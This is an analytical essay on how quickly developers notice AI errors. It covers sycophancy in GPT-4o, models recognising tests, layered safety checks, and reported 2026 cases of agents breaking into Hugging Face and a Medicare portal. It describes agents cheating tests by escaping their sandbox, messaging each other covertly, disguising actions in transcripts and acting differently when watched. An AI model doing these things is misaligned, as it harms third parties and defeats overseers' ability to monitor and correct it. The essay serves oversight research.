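AI developers can make a similar mistake about what their users like. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update got through the checks.

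The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guide training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favor answers that agree with them.

OpenAI's standard tests before release gave generally good results, and the small number of users who received the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who try out each new model said that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured it. The company therefore had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease. It chose to release the update, which it has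 since called the wrong decision.

A bigger A/B test would probably have given the same result with more confidence. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up ratings, among other measures, and those ratings were part of what had gone wrong in training, so the tests could hardly reveal the problem.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Error latency was about three days from the start of the release, and full correction took roughly two more.

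That speed supports the hope that people can correct AI services as they go. But anyone could recognize this error by reading the answers. If the model had instead given people in distress slightly worse advice that sounded sensible, it might have received the same ratings for months. OpenAI has said it will add tests for sycophancy and let staff judgement block a release even when the numbers look good. The tests address a known error, but staff judgement could also help with new ones.

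### Wentworth's argument

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth argues that if this loop works for AI, people will probably survive, so anyone who wants to reduce the danger should focus on how it could fail. Two well-known causes of failure are a jump in capability so large that the first design has to be right, and a system that behaves well during tests to deceive the testers. Wentworth spends most of the essay on failures that need neither.

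He begins with an executive who worries about errors in the company's software and pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some of the errors. They also stop the software from reporting others, so it fails silently, and customers are no better off.

Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. This corrects the faults that raters notice and favors those they consistently overlook. Selection alone is enough to cause this, so the model doesn't have to be clever or deceptive. He thinks one of the most likely ways to fail is that a developer sees early problems and, without dealing with their causes, trains the model until nobody can easily notice them.

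An example with invented numbers shows how hidden faults could accumulate. Suppose each attempt to correct a visible fault has a 60 percent chance of removing it, a 30 percent chance of leaving it visible, and a 10 percent chance of hiding it. If the developer keeps trying until the fault is no longer visible, the chance that it is hidden rather than removed is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or one in seven. After the developer has dealt with twenty such faults, the tests find none, but the chance that at least one remains is 1 − (6/7)²⁰, or about 95 percent.

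His next group of failures comes from not knowing what to look for. In his example, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage, finds that it works, and publishes the plans without asking whether it could be turned into a bomb. Testing the generator would not lead them to ask. People could ask an AI system what to worry about, but he doubts that they could judge the answer. He imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder from dung, charcoal and brimstone. If one adviser said that the powder would explode and another said that the ritual let people see distant places, the lord would not know enough to tell which was right. People also find it hard to choose experts in fields they don't understand, so they may not notice that their advisers are bad.

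The last group is about getting what one measures, an idea he takes from Paul Christiano, another writer on AI safety. Trial and error can teach a system to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to observe, but it can't in the same way teach a system to help Bob work out whether he *should*. Similarly, police can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crimes or by discouraging reports. As systems get better at improving the numbers, the numbers could mean less and less, and people might never agree that something had gone wrong.

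Wentworth considers the objection that organizations already reward people for hiding problems, yet civilization has survived. He answers that it survived only because twentieth-century abilities made it hard to wipe out humanity. That is a fair point, but it implies that hidden problems are not fatal by themselves. Their danger depends on how much harm they can do before someone discovers them, and for many bounded services that harm would be limited.

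The GPT-4o update fits his account of human feedback quite well. Users' ratings helped produce a fault, and a test based partly on ratings missed it. But the behavior that satisfied the raters was outright flattery, which people outside the test noticed within days. So training on a measure can stop that measure from detecting a fault, while other people can still notice it.

### Models that recognize a test

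Selection can also hide a fault by making a model behave differently in tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that the resulting measurement may be wrong in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it examined internally distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model because the model so often said it was probably being tested. Models may not act on this distinction, and a model that mentions its suspicion at least warns the testers. But the ability seems to grow with model size, so later models may recognize tests more often.

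Test recognition weakens the evidence from trials without failures. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the model recognized four fifths of the tests and behaved unusually well in those, only the other 600 measure its normal behavior, and the limit rises to 1 in 200. If it recognized all of them, the tests set no limit on its normal failure rate.

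A DNA-screening service built on a language model could have this problem without any motive to deceive. If its operator's disguised test orders all have the same odd format, training may teach the service to be strict with that format. The operator can reduce the risk by building the tests from real orders.

### Several checks at once

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* accepts much of this but still relies on trial and error. It argues that nobody is likely to understand AI well enough in time to know in advance that training will produce a model with the intended aims. It proposes about half a dozen largely independent checks, or "bumpers," to detect when training has failed to do so. These include examining a model's internal workings, trying to provoke bad behavior, and monitoring the model after release.

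When a check finds a warning sign, the developers look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training, and train differently from there. This partly answers Wentworth, because it is meant to fix the cause instead of hiding the first symptom. But Anthropic acknowledges that each round also selects to some degree for models that pass the checks, whether or not they are safe. It thinks thousands of rounds might be safe if developers had excellent versions of all the checks, but a handful could produce a dangerous model that passes if they had only two or three checks and bad luck.

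In the earlier calculation, one fault in seven stayed hidden. Suppose the developer adds a second check that reveals 80 percent of the hidden faults, and never uses it to guide training. The chance that a given fault stays hidden falls to about 3 percent, but with twenty faults, the chance that at least one stays hidden is still 44 percent. If the developer starts adjusting the model until the second check also finds no faults, that check will gradually lose its value.

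A shared cause of failure can undo most of the benefit of having several checks, as it can with several patching systems. Six independent checks that each miss a tenth of bad models would together miss one in a million. But if one bad model in a hundred has an ability that defeats all six, they would miss about one in a hundred. The ability to recognize tests is an obvious candidate, since several of the proposed checks are tests. Examining a model's internal workings should be harder to defeat that way.

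Anthropic also proposes that researchers who know all the checks deliberately build a model with harmful aims and try to get it past all of them. If they succeeded, the checks would need improvement, but failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because other harmful models could differ from theirs in many ways.

In support of its plan, the company reports essentially no naturally occurring cases of a model with unintended aims that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody could have reported a case that no test reveals. The overlap between checks would be more informative, because it can be used to estimate how many faults both checks missed. If one check finds 20 faults and another finds 15, with 12 in common, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15/12, or 25. The two checks have found 23 of these, so about two remain.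 The estimate is too low if some faults are hard for both checks to find.

The proposal covers only systems at about the level of human experts. Anthropic expects the proposal's main assumptions to start failing for systems that reason much better than people. It also works only if competitors and regulators leave developers enough time to go back and train again.

### Whether trial and error could still succeed

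Max Harms replied to Wentworth in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He imagines a human-level AI that its developers mostly control and have trained to accept correction, though with some mistakes in the training. Specialists study its internal workings and set traps for it. Harms agrees with Wentworth that going on from there to a superhuman system would be reckless and would probably fail, but he disagrees that anyone can be sure of failure.

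Harms reduces Wentworth's list to three dangers and guesses how likely each is to bring disaster: 25 percent for a sudden jump in ability, 50 percent for hidden problems and deception, and 70 percent for confusion about what to aim for and how to measure it. If the dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. Harms calls this thinking out loud. If the dangers tend to occur together, the chance could be as high as 30 percent.

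Harms hopes, in part, that an AI trained to accept correction would search its own thinking for problems and report them. A critic of the essay objects that training can reward only answers that look like the result of such a search, and that producing these answers may be easier than really searching. Harms compares this to teaching algebra. A student who passes one test may have learned a trick, but if the student also passes harder tests and can explain the principles, at some point it is reasonable to conclude that the student knows algebra. The critic thinks this reasoning mostly fails in practice. He argues that when people measure an easy thing in order to learn about a hard one, they are usually wrong about how the two are related and would often do better to ignore the measurement.

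CAST partly supports the critic. Extra heartbeats did predict death, but suppressing them increased deaths, when doctors had expected it to save lives. The investigators corrected this mistake by counting deaths. Harms's position is therefore stronger where someone can eventually observe the outcome itself. For example, independent investigators can count break-ins on patched computers without relying on the patching service's reports. If a monitoring service exists to prevent a single catastrophe, they have nothing comparable to count beforehand, and the first failure may be a first critical try, from which nobody could learn. The critic's warning is hardest to dismiss in this case, because the operators would have to judge the service by drills and indirect signs.

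## How long AI developers took to notice their own systems' errors

AI developers test how well a new model can break into computers by letting it try inside a closed environment. In 2026, models in several of these tests attacked real organizations outside that environment, and others broke into or misused real websites while doing research tasks. The developers ran these models themselves and kept records of what they did, so the time between each incident and its discovery is the most direct evidence available on how quickly people notice an AI system's errors.

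The models were running as agents, meaning they carried out long series of actions without a person approving each one. In the table, a case counts as recognized once the developer knows that its own model was responsible. All dates are in 2026.

| Case | Happened | Developer recognized it | Told those affected | Public | Who found it | Event to recognition | Recognition to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
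| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (victim), 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face found the break-in, OpenAI the cause | 9 days | 1 day |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | About 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI, in old records | About 54 days | About 43 days |
| Three Anthropic incidents | From April, days unknown | July, day unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic, in old records | Roughly 3–4 months for the earliest | Under 3 weeks |
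| Fourth Anthropic incident | January, day unknown | August, day unknown | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic, in records its first search missed | 6–8 months | 9–39 days |
| OpenAI agents on outside websites | May–July | Unknown | Unknown | Early September | Outside investigators and Reuters | Unknown | Unknown |

Most of the Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report. The Medicare dates are in Australian time, and most come from government documents summarized in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

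Anthropic took the longest, needing six to eight months to find its January incident. In every case with usable dates, the developer took longer to recognize the problem than to make it public. No developer recognized any of these cases while it was happening. OpenAI recognized the fault in its flattering GPT-4o update in about three days, but millions of people were reading that model's answers, while hardly anyone was looking at what these agents did.

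Even nine days is too slow for some harms. By the rough limit for harms that feed on themselves, a developer that takes nine days to notice an error could at best control harms that take about six days or longer to double, and only if the repair were instant.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents got into its internal systems on Saturday 11 July, during a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve, and they were looking for a way to cheat.

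Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring exposed the attack by connecting several warning signs. Hugging Face then used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The company could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but it did not know whose system it was, and it reported the case to law enforcement.

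On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own network. Agents had also caused this activity, but it was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators looked into it and on 20 July found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in.

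OpenAI linked the attack to its agents because the agents set off a separate alarm six days after the attack ended, and because the victim had already investigated. Without this second round of misbehavior, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the link.

OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July and wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is accurate for activity in OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had found and stopped the break-in before the two companies' investigators spoke.

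*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI realized its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement, at least a week after the first signs of trouble. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives much the same dates for the break-in and for the first contact about its cause, so any serious errors in the article don't seem to be in this part of the timeline. The report also explains why OpenAI had started looking through its records, which Reuters could not explain.

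The technical report also describes three earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared software store, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the store as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, perhaps because they expected a hacking test to set off such alerts.

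The third warning came on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents made the store unavailable. This time responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the store offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store went into service.

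People at OpenAI therefore had part of the answer more than six weeks before the attack. The report acknowledges that although responders had come across the message board on 27 June, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it or see its significance in early July. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company's investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded models for using tools they weren't meant to use, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also recounts.

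That last finding affects which date to count from, because rewarding this behavior in training was a mistake made before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during a training run. Counted from that date, recognition took 69 days instead of nine.

An outside investigation covers only part of this history. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI detected the incident, so the company's account of its own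 delay can be checked independently only against Hugging Face's dates and Reuters' sources.

### Cases in old records

The Hugging Face attack prompted both companies to search their records for similar cases. According to Information Age, OpenAI reviewed billions of agent runs and found that on 19 June, an agent researching medical spending had broken into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had not noticed the break-in either.

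OpenAI took about 54 days to find the case and another 29 to report it, a total of 83 days. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives 84 because it combines an American date with an Australian one. OpenAI sent its report to a public mailbox for tips about security flaws. Nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours, and staff did not confirm that the flaw existed until 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

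The second delay also left a government system exposed. The flaw the agent had used was still there in September, so for about a month OpenAI knew of a weakness that the government was unaware of. Anyone else who found it could have used it too.

Anthropic searched 141,006 test sessions and found three incidents, the earliest in April. In August, it found a fourth that the search had missed, which occurred in January and involved an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to publish quickly, and that the search missed a set of sessions that also had internet access. Staff found these sessions while collecting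 transcripts to give to METR.

In this case, the prospect of showing records to an outsider led to the discovery before METR had investigated anything. No one intervened to end the January run, which stopped when the model used up its allowance of computation.

Outsiders found the last group of cases. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had left messages for each other on a German-language wiki. On 9 September it reported that six sets of independent investigators had found similar traces on more than ten other sites, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*. The Indian Express (2026) lists some of these sites, including a chemistry wiki and the personal websites of two Polish technology workers. The agents had permission to read the web but not to post on it.

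It is unclear when OpenAI learned of each site. The Standard reports that the company chose not to disclose the wiki case until Reuters published it, which suggests that OpenAI already knew about it. The company told ITPro that it was reviewing the most severe cases first and was still examining spam-like activity. That order makes sense, but it could leave the owner of a small website waiting a long time to hear from OpenAI.

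The table contains seven cases, counting the three Anthropic incidents separately and the websites as one group. The developers found five of them in later searches, a victim found one, and outsiders found the last one.

### Why known cases understate the delay

Most of these intervals depend on when somebody started looking. Anthropic's January incident took six to eight months to find because the Hugging Face attack, which prompted the search, happened in July. If that attack had come a year later, or if the agents had failed to get in, the incident might have sat unnoticed in the records for another year.

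Cases that nobody has found yet are also missing from the table, and they will have longer delays when someone finds them. Suppose incidents occur at a steady rate and the delays before recognition follow an exponential distribution with a true average of *m*. After a period *T*, with *a* = *T*/*m*, developers have recognized a share of

1 − (1 − e^(−*a*))/*a*

of the incidents, and the average delay among the recognized ones is

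*m* · (*a* − 2 + (*a* + 2)·e^(−*a*)) / (*a* − 1 + e^(−*a*)).

If developers take an average of twelve months to notice an incident, then after the first twelve months they will have noticed only 37 percent of the incidents, with an average delay of 3.4 months. Even after five years, the average delay in the known cases is about nine months. Agents able to break into a company are recent, so the record is still at an early stage, when the known cases understate the average delay.

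Real searches also miss things, as Anthropic's first one did. METR warns that its data left out a small part of the agents' activity, and that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined, an agent successfully disguised what it was doing, though always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two statements may refer to different records, but a search that relies on transcripts becomes unreliable if agents learn to alter them.

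Outsiders have even less information, because they can find messages left on a public wiki but can't search a developer's private logs. According to The Decoder, METR has asked for investigators to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run automated searches over training data, partly to learn how often similar incidents occurred. Until someone carries out that kind of investigation, nobody outside the companies can say what share of incidents the table contains.

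### Tests and protective services

Some differences between these tests and a patching or monitoring service are reassuring. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what its models could do. In later experiments with the setup and instructions that customers get, models attacked systems outside their task less than a hundredth as often. Another AI system, which reviews risky actions in some of OpenAI's products, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs the company checked. These results are preliminary and come from the company itself, but a service built for public use would plausibly have more protection than a research prototype.

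Other differences make errors harder to notice. An agent that is supposed to look up medical statistics has no reason to write files on a government server, so anyone who reads the record can see that something went wrong. But a patching service has permission to enter other people's machines and change their programs, so a harmful change would look much like its normal work, just as the alert of 27 June apparently looked like part of a hacking test.

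Hugging Face also had a reason to look, because someone was taking its data, whereas a missed DNA order gives nobody such a reason. The developers could search old transcripts because they had kept them, but hospitals and power companies may not let the operator of a patching service store a full record of what it does on their machines.

### Limited harm and changed practice

Supporters of gradual stabilization can still find encouragement in how modest the harm was. At Hugging Face, the agents downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data, but the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor" and reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. In Anthropic's January incident, the model read one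 person's personal information.

One company's error also led another to look for its own, within weeks. This is roughly how Drexler expects developers to behave.

However, the harm stayed small largely because of the agents' goal. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. Once inside, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to having administrative control over several groups of machines. If they had been trying to destroy data, they would have had about a week after that before OpenAI knew the agents were its own.

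OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, the day it recognized the connection, but took another nine days to finish shutting down this family of models, as long as recognition had taken. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the models, but on 29 July they found one more version still in use.

OpenAI has since been expanding its use of AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning and its actions, and wants them to cover all work in which a model can use tools. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging something. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and if the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers, and a tool for finding and halting all tests of one kind across the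 company.

The rule about pausing may matter most. On 27 June, the staff had an alert and a correct explanation of where it came from, yet they let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would need proof that nothing was wrong to let it continue. An hour in total would also be much shorter than the 13 hours the agents spent spreading through Hugging Face's systems. But the first half hour starts when a monitor flags something, so it doesn't include any time an agent misbehaves before then, or cases that no monitor notices.

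OpenAI claims that if its present monitors had been running in July, they would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weak evidence that they would catch the next incident, because the company already knew what had happened when it made the comparison, and it acknowledges that hindsight had helped it get better at finding this type of behavior. The alert would also have come after the three warnings people had already received. An unannounced drill using kinds of violations the monitors' designers have not seen would be a stronger test. OpenAI's plan to test its controls regularly with automated probes is a partial step toward this.

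Anthropic has acknowledged that monitoring its test records more closely in real time would probably have caught its incidents sooner, according to NDTV Profit. Its pre-release checks had not revealed behavior this severe, the Indian Express reports. The company has since added tests for such behavior, including a deliberately broken hacking exercise with no permitted solution. It has also promised METR broad access, including to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

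After the attack, which came over a weekend, Hugging Face also changed its practice so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

The later searches give mixed evidence of how well the new attention works. OpenAI found the Medicare case about three weeks after it announced the Hugging Face attack, which is fairly quick given the enormous set of records involved. Anthropic's first search was also quick, but it missed the oldest case. Neither result shows how soon a monitor would catch an unfamiliar error as it happens. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026), the security researcher Ax Sharma concludes that if a laboratory with OpenAI's resources can't see its own agent probing someone else's system, other organizations should assume that they can't either, unless they have dedicated monitoring.

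### Reporting deadlines

Lawmakers have also tried to speed up the response to AI incidents, by setting deadlines for reporting them to the authorities.

| Rules | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
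| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident, or the risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer learns of the incident, or of facts that give it good reason to believe one occurred |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European code, which developers sign voluntarily, adds detail to this legal duty.

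None of these time limits starts when the incident happens. OpenAI recognized its part in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so a five-day limit would have run until 25 July. If the limit had started at the break-in, it would have ended on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

A deadline of this kind could have helped more in the Medicare case, where OpenAI waited 29 days after finding the problem. A 15-day limit would have ended on about 27 August and a 72-hour limit on about 15 August. But neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the problem, and these rules require a report to a regulator, which may not be the organization that has to fix the flaw.

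The rules may not cover such incidents. California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although it also has a category for some models that deceive their developers to get around controls. OpenAI told ITPro that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting such misbehavior and that it was preparing its own framework. A gradual plan needs to learn from near misses above all, but a law limited to serious harm lets developers decide whether to report most of them.

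Starting the reporting deadline at discovery can also discourage developers from looking for errors. A company that reads its old transcripts may find something it has to report within days, and it can avoid that deadline by leaving them unread. New York's wording about good reason to believe limits this a little, since a developer can't ignore clear signs until it has completed an investigation. To shorten error latency itself, a law would have to set a deadline for looking, such as by requiring developers to review the records of every high-risk test within a week after it ends.

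## Gradual stabilization and a single decisive act compared

A duty to review test records promptly would help people find survivable mistakes sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, however, argues for a pivotal act because he believes some AI project will soon make a mistake that kills everyone unless somebody prevents it.

### Why Yudkowsky expects small measures to fail

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argues that there is a deadline. Chips for training AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker groups will be able to build a dangerous system. He guesses that two years after the first group can destroy the world, five more will be able to. If the largest developers agreed to hold back, that would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere.

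Yudkowsky argues that a developer can't solve this problem by building only weak, harmless systems, because a competitor will build a stronger one. So he thinks somebody has to use AI to stop the other projects. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this, and calls it a mild overestimate of how much power a pivotal act requires. He uses it to test other people's plans by asking whether the AI they have in mind could do something that drastic and still be easy to control.

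Yudkowsky thinks no AI could be both passively safe and able to stop every rival project against the will of the people running them. A system is passively safe if it is too weak to do much harm whatever it tries. An AI that could stop every rival can do things its makers could not work out for themselves, and it could use the same abilities against its makers. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as its operators maintain the properties that prevent a meltdown.

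His other main argument concerns learning. He thinks people would work out how to make such an AI safe within a hundred years if they had unlimited attempts, but that they have to succeed the first time a failure would be unrecoverable. He accepts that weaker systems will teach developers a lot beforehand, but doubts that the lessons will carry over, because some problems may not appear in weaker systems and others may return after a first patch.

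One such problem is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky reasons that if this problem is typical in how early it appears, about half of the problems of superhuman AI will appear after it. Developers could try to produce those later problems early, in a laboratory, but this would work only if they foresaw all the dangerous ones, succeeded in producing them, and found solutions that still worked outside the laboratory.

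These arguments about learning also count against a pivotal act. The AI that carries it out has to work the first time too, and Yudkowsky points out that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs. He would accept an AI capable of a pivotal act if it had less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. A gradual plan may also face a critical try, but it allows some practice first. The act's advantage therefore comes from the deadline, which is when a rival would destroy the world. *AGI Ruin* variously puts this at six months, a year, two years or three, without calculating any of these figures. If the real figure were thirty years, weak protections would have time to improve.

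### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement includes *A Closer Look at Before and After*, which divides AI development into a time before AI systems could kill everyone and a time after. In the first period, developers have to align an AI, meaning give it the aims they intend. That alignment then has to last into the second period, under conditions in which nobody could safely have tested it.

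Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI before it has real power to letting your co-worker Bob play dictator of your town before making him dictator of your country. Bob might behave well because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so the trial reveals little about what he would do with an army. Developers could trick an AI into thinking it had a chance to take over, but an AI that falls for the trick is not the one they need to worry about. They could also study its internal workings to predict what it would do with real power, but the prediction would rely on an untested theory of how an AI's thinking changes as it grows more capable. Having several superhuman AIs police each other doesn't avoid the problem either, they argue, because that arrangement also has to work the first time.

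They want the world to back away from building superhuman AI at all, so they now argue against a pivotal act as much as against the gradual plan.

In *A non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, an online discussion of the book, an alignment researcher doubts that the second period would arrive without warning. There would be many Bobs, each more capable than the last. They would do an intern's work, then a manager's, and might eventually run a town and a province. To all seem loyal until the final day, they would have to hide their aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher instead expects failures that grow in size, so people who ignored them all would have had "many shots and missed them all".

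Others in the discussion reply that developers already see growing failures and patch them one by one without fixing the cause. One adds that developers may improve their monitoring after every failure, but its final test comes only when an AI really can take over, and they can't repeat that test. Another concedes that there might be a warning, because an AI with only a 10 percent chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected a more powerful successor to replace it.

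The attack on Hugging Face gives both sides some support. The researcher predicts serious failures by systems that are far from able to take over the world, and this was one. But OpenAI's staff had already received three warnings, so a visible failure does not guarantee an adequate response.

In his latest essay on the subject, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky says that by "only one try" he means that a project can have many parts that allow retries and still allow only one attempt as a whole. He complains that critics treat the phrase as a claim that nobody can learn anything beforehand. One of his examples is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA built to receive software updates by radio. On 11 November 1982, after the lander had worked on Mars for six years, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote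 the software that pointed the antenna, and the engineers never regained contact.

That error destroyed the means of correcting it, so the correction time was infinite however quickly the engineers noticed. The same thing could happen on Earth if an automatic patching service sent out a patch that disabled the part of a computer that receives patches. Technicians could still visit the computer, which NASA could not do on Mars, but such visits took days after CrowdStrike's faulty update.

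His other main example is similar to a timing condition calculated with the wrong numbers. Before the Second World War, France left a gap in its fortifications at the Ardennes forest. The French command calculated that a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would leave time to bring up troops. The Germans crossed too fast for that, and France fell. French soldiers had many smaller fights to learn from, but losing the war ended their chance to apply the lessons.

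Yudkowsky is right that being able to retry the parts does not make a failure of the whole recoverable. But we can't infer from this how likely the whole is to succeed. A commenter on *Irretrievability* observes that Germany also had only one attempt, and it worked. Those odds depend on how much people can learn from the parts, which the essay illustrates with analogies but does not estimate.

### Critch's process and Yudkowsky's reply

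Andrew Critch agrees that no weak act would be enough. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he accepts that the world needs a large change of direction but objects to having one laboratory, person or AI bring it about. Several states and companies could instead each make part of the change, which he calls a pivotal process.

His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, and a pivotal process if some companies designed the devices, others built them and governments installed them in their own territory.

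Critch thinks a gradual process would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once. He also thinks it would be easier, even though coordinating so many institutions is hard. A laboratory that planned to burn everyone else's chips would frighten its rivals, who would hurry to carry out pivotal acts of their own. It would also need employees willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

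In a comment below the essay, Yudkowsky replied that the example was too vague to evaluate. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. A plan can sound less frightening just because it leaves out the details.

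Other commenters on Critch's essay asked about false alarms, and about what would happen if an American system detected a rogue AI in Russia or China. Even if only one check in a billion produced a false alarm, a network that checked a billion computers once a day would destroy somebody's equipment about once a day. Another worry was that software able to recognize a rogue AI would be complicated and need frequent updates, so a skilled AI could probably hack it.

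Critch had asked readers to assume that his immune system would work so that he could discuss how people might build it. The reply therefore does not refute his argument that a shared process would provoke less fear. It does show that sharing the work does not remove the need for force, because a monitoring service for computing sites would also have to deal with a government that refused inspections. Governments already have milder tools than drones, such as trade sanctions, but a determined country could withstand them for years.

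The disagreement between the two men is also partly about arithmetic. In an invented example, each weak measure stops 5 percent of the dangerous projects that earlier measures missed. Fifty such measures together stop about 92 percent, so weak acts can add up to a great deal even when none of them is pivotal. But if there are twenty dangerous projects and any one could destroy the world, the chance of stopping all twenty is still only about 20 percent. With a hundred measures it rises to about 89 percent, provided that the measures have no common gap.

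### Carlsmith on first critical tries

Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) asks whether there has to be a first critical try. He first points out that such tries are common and mostly harmless. If a bottle of water I drink from contains a deadly poison, I won't learn from my mistake, but the water is almost certainly fine.

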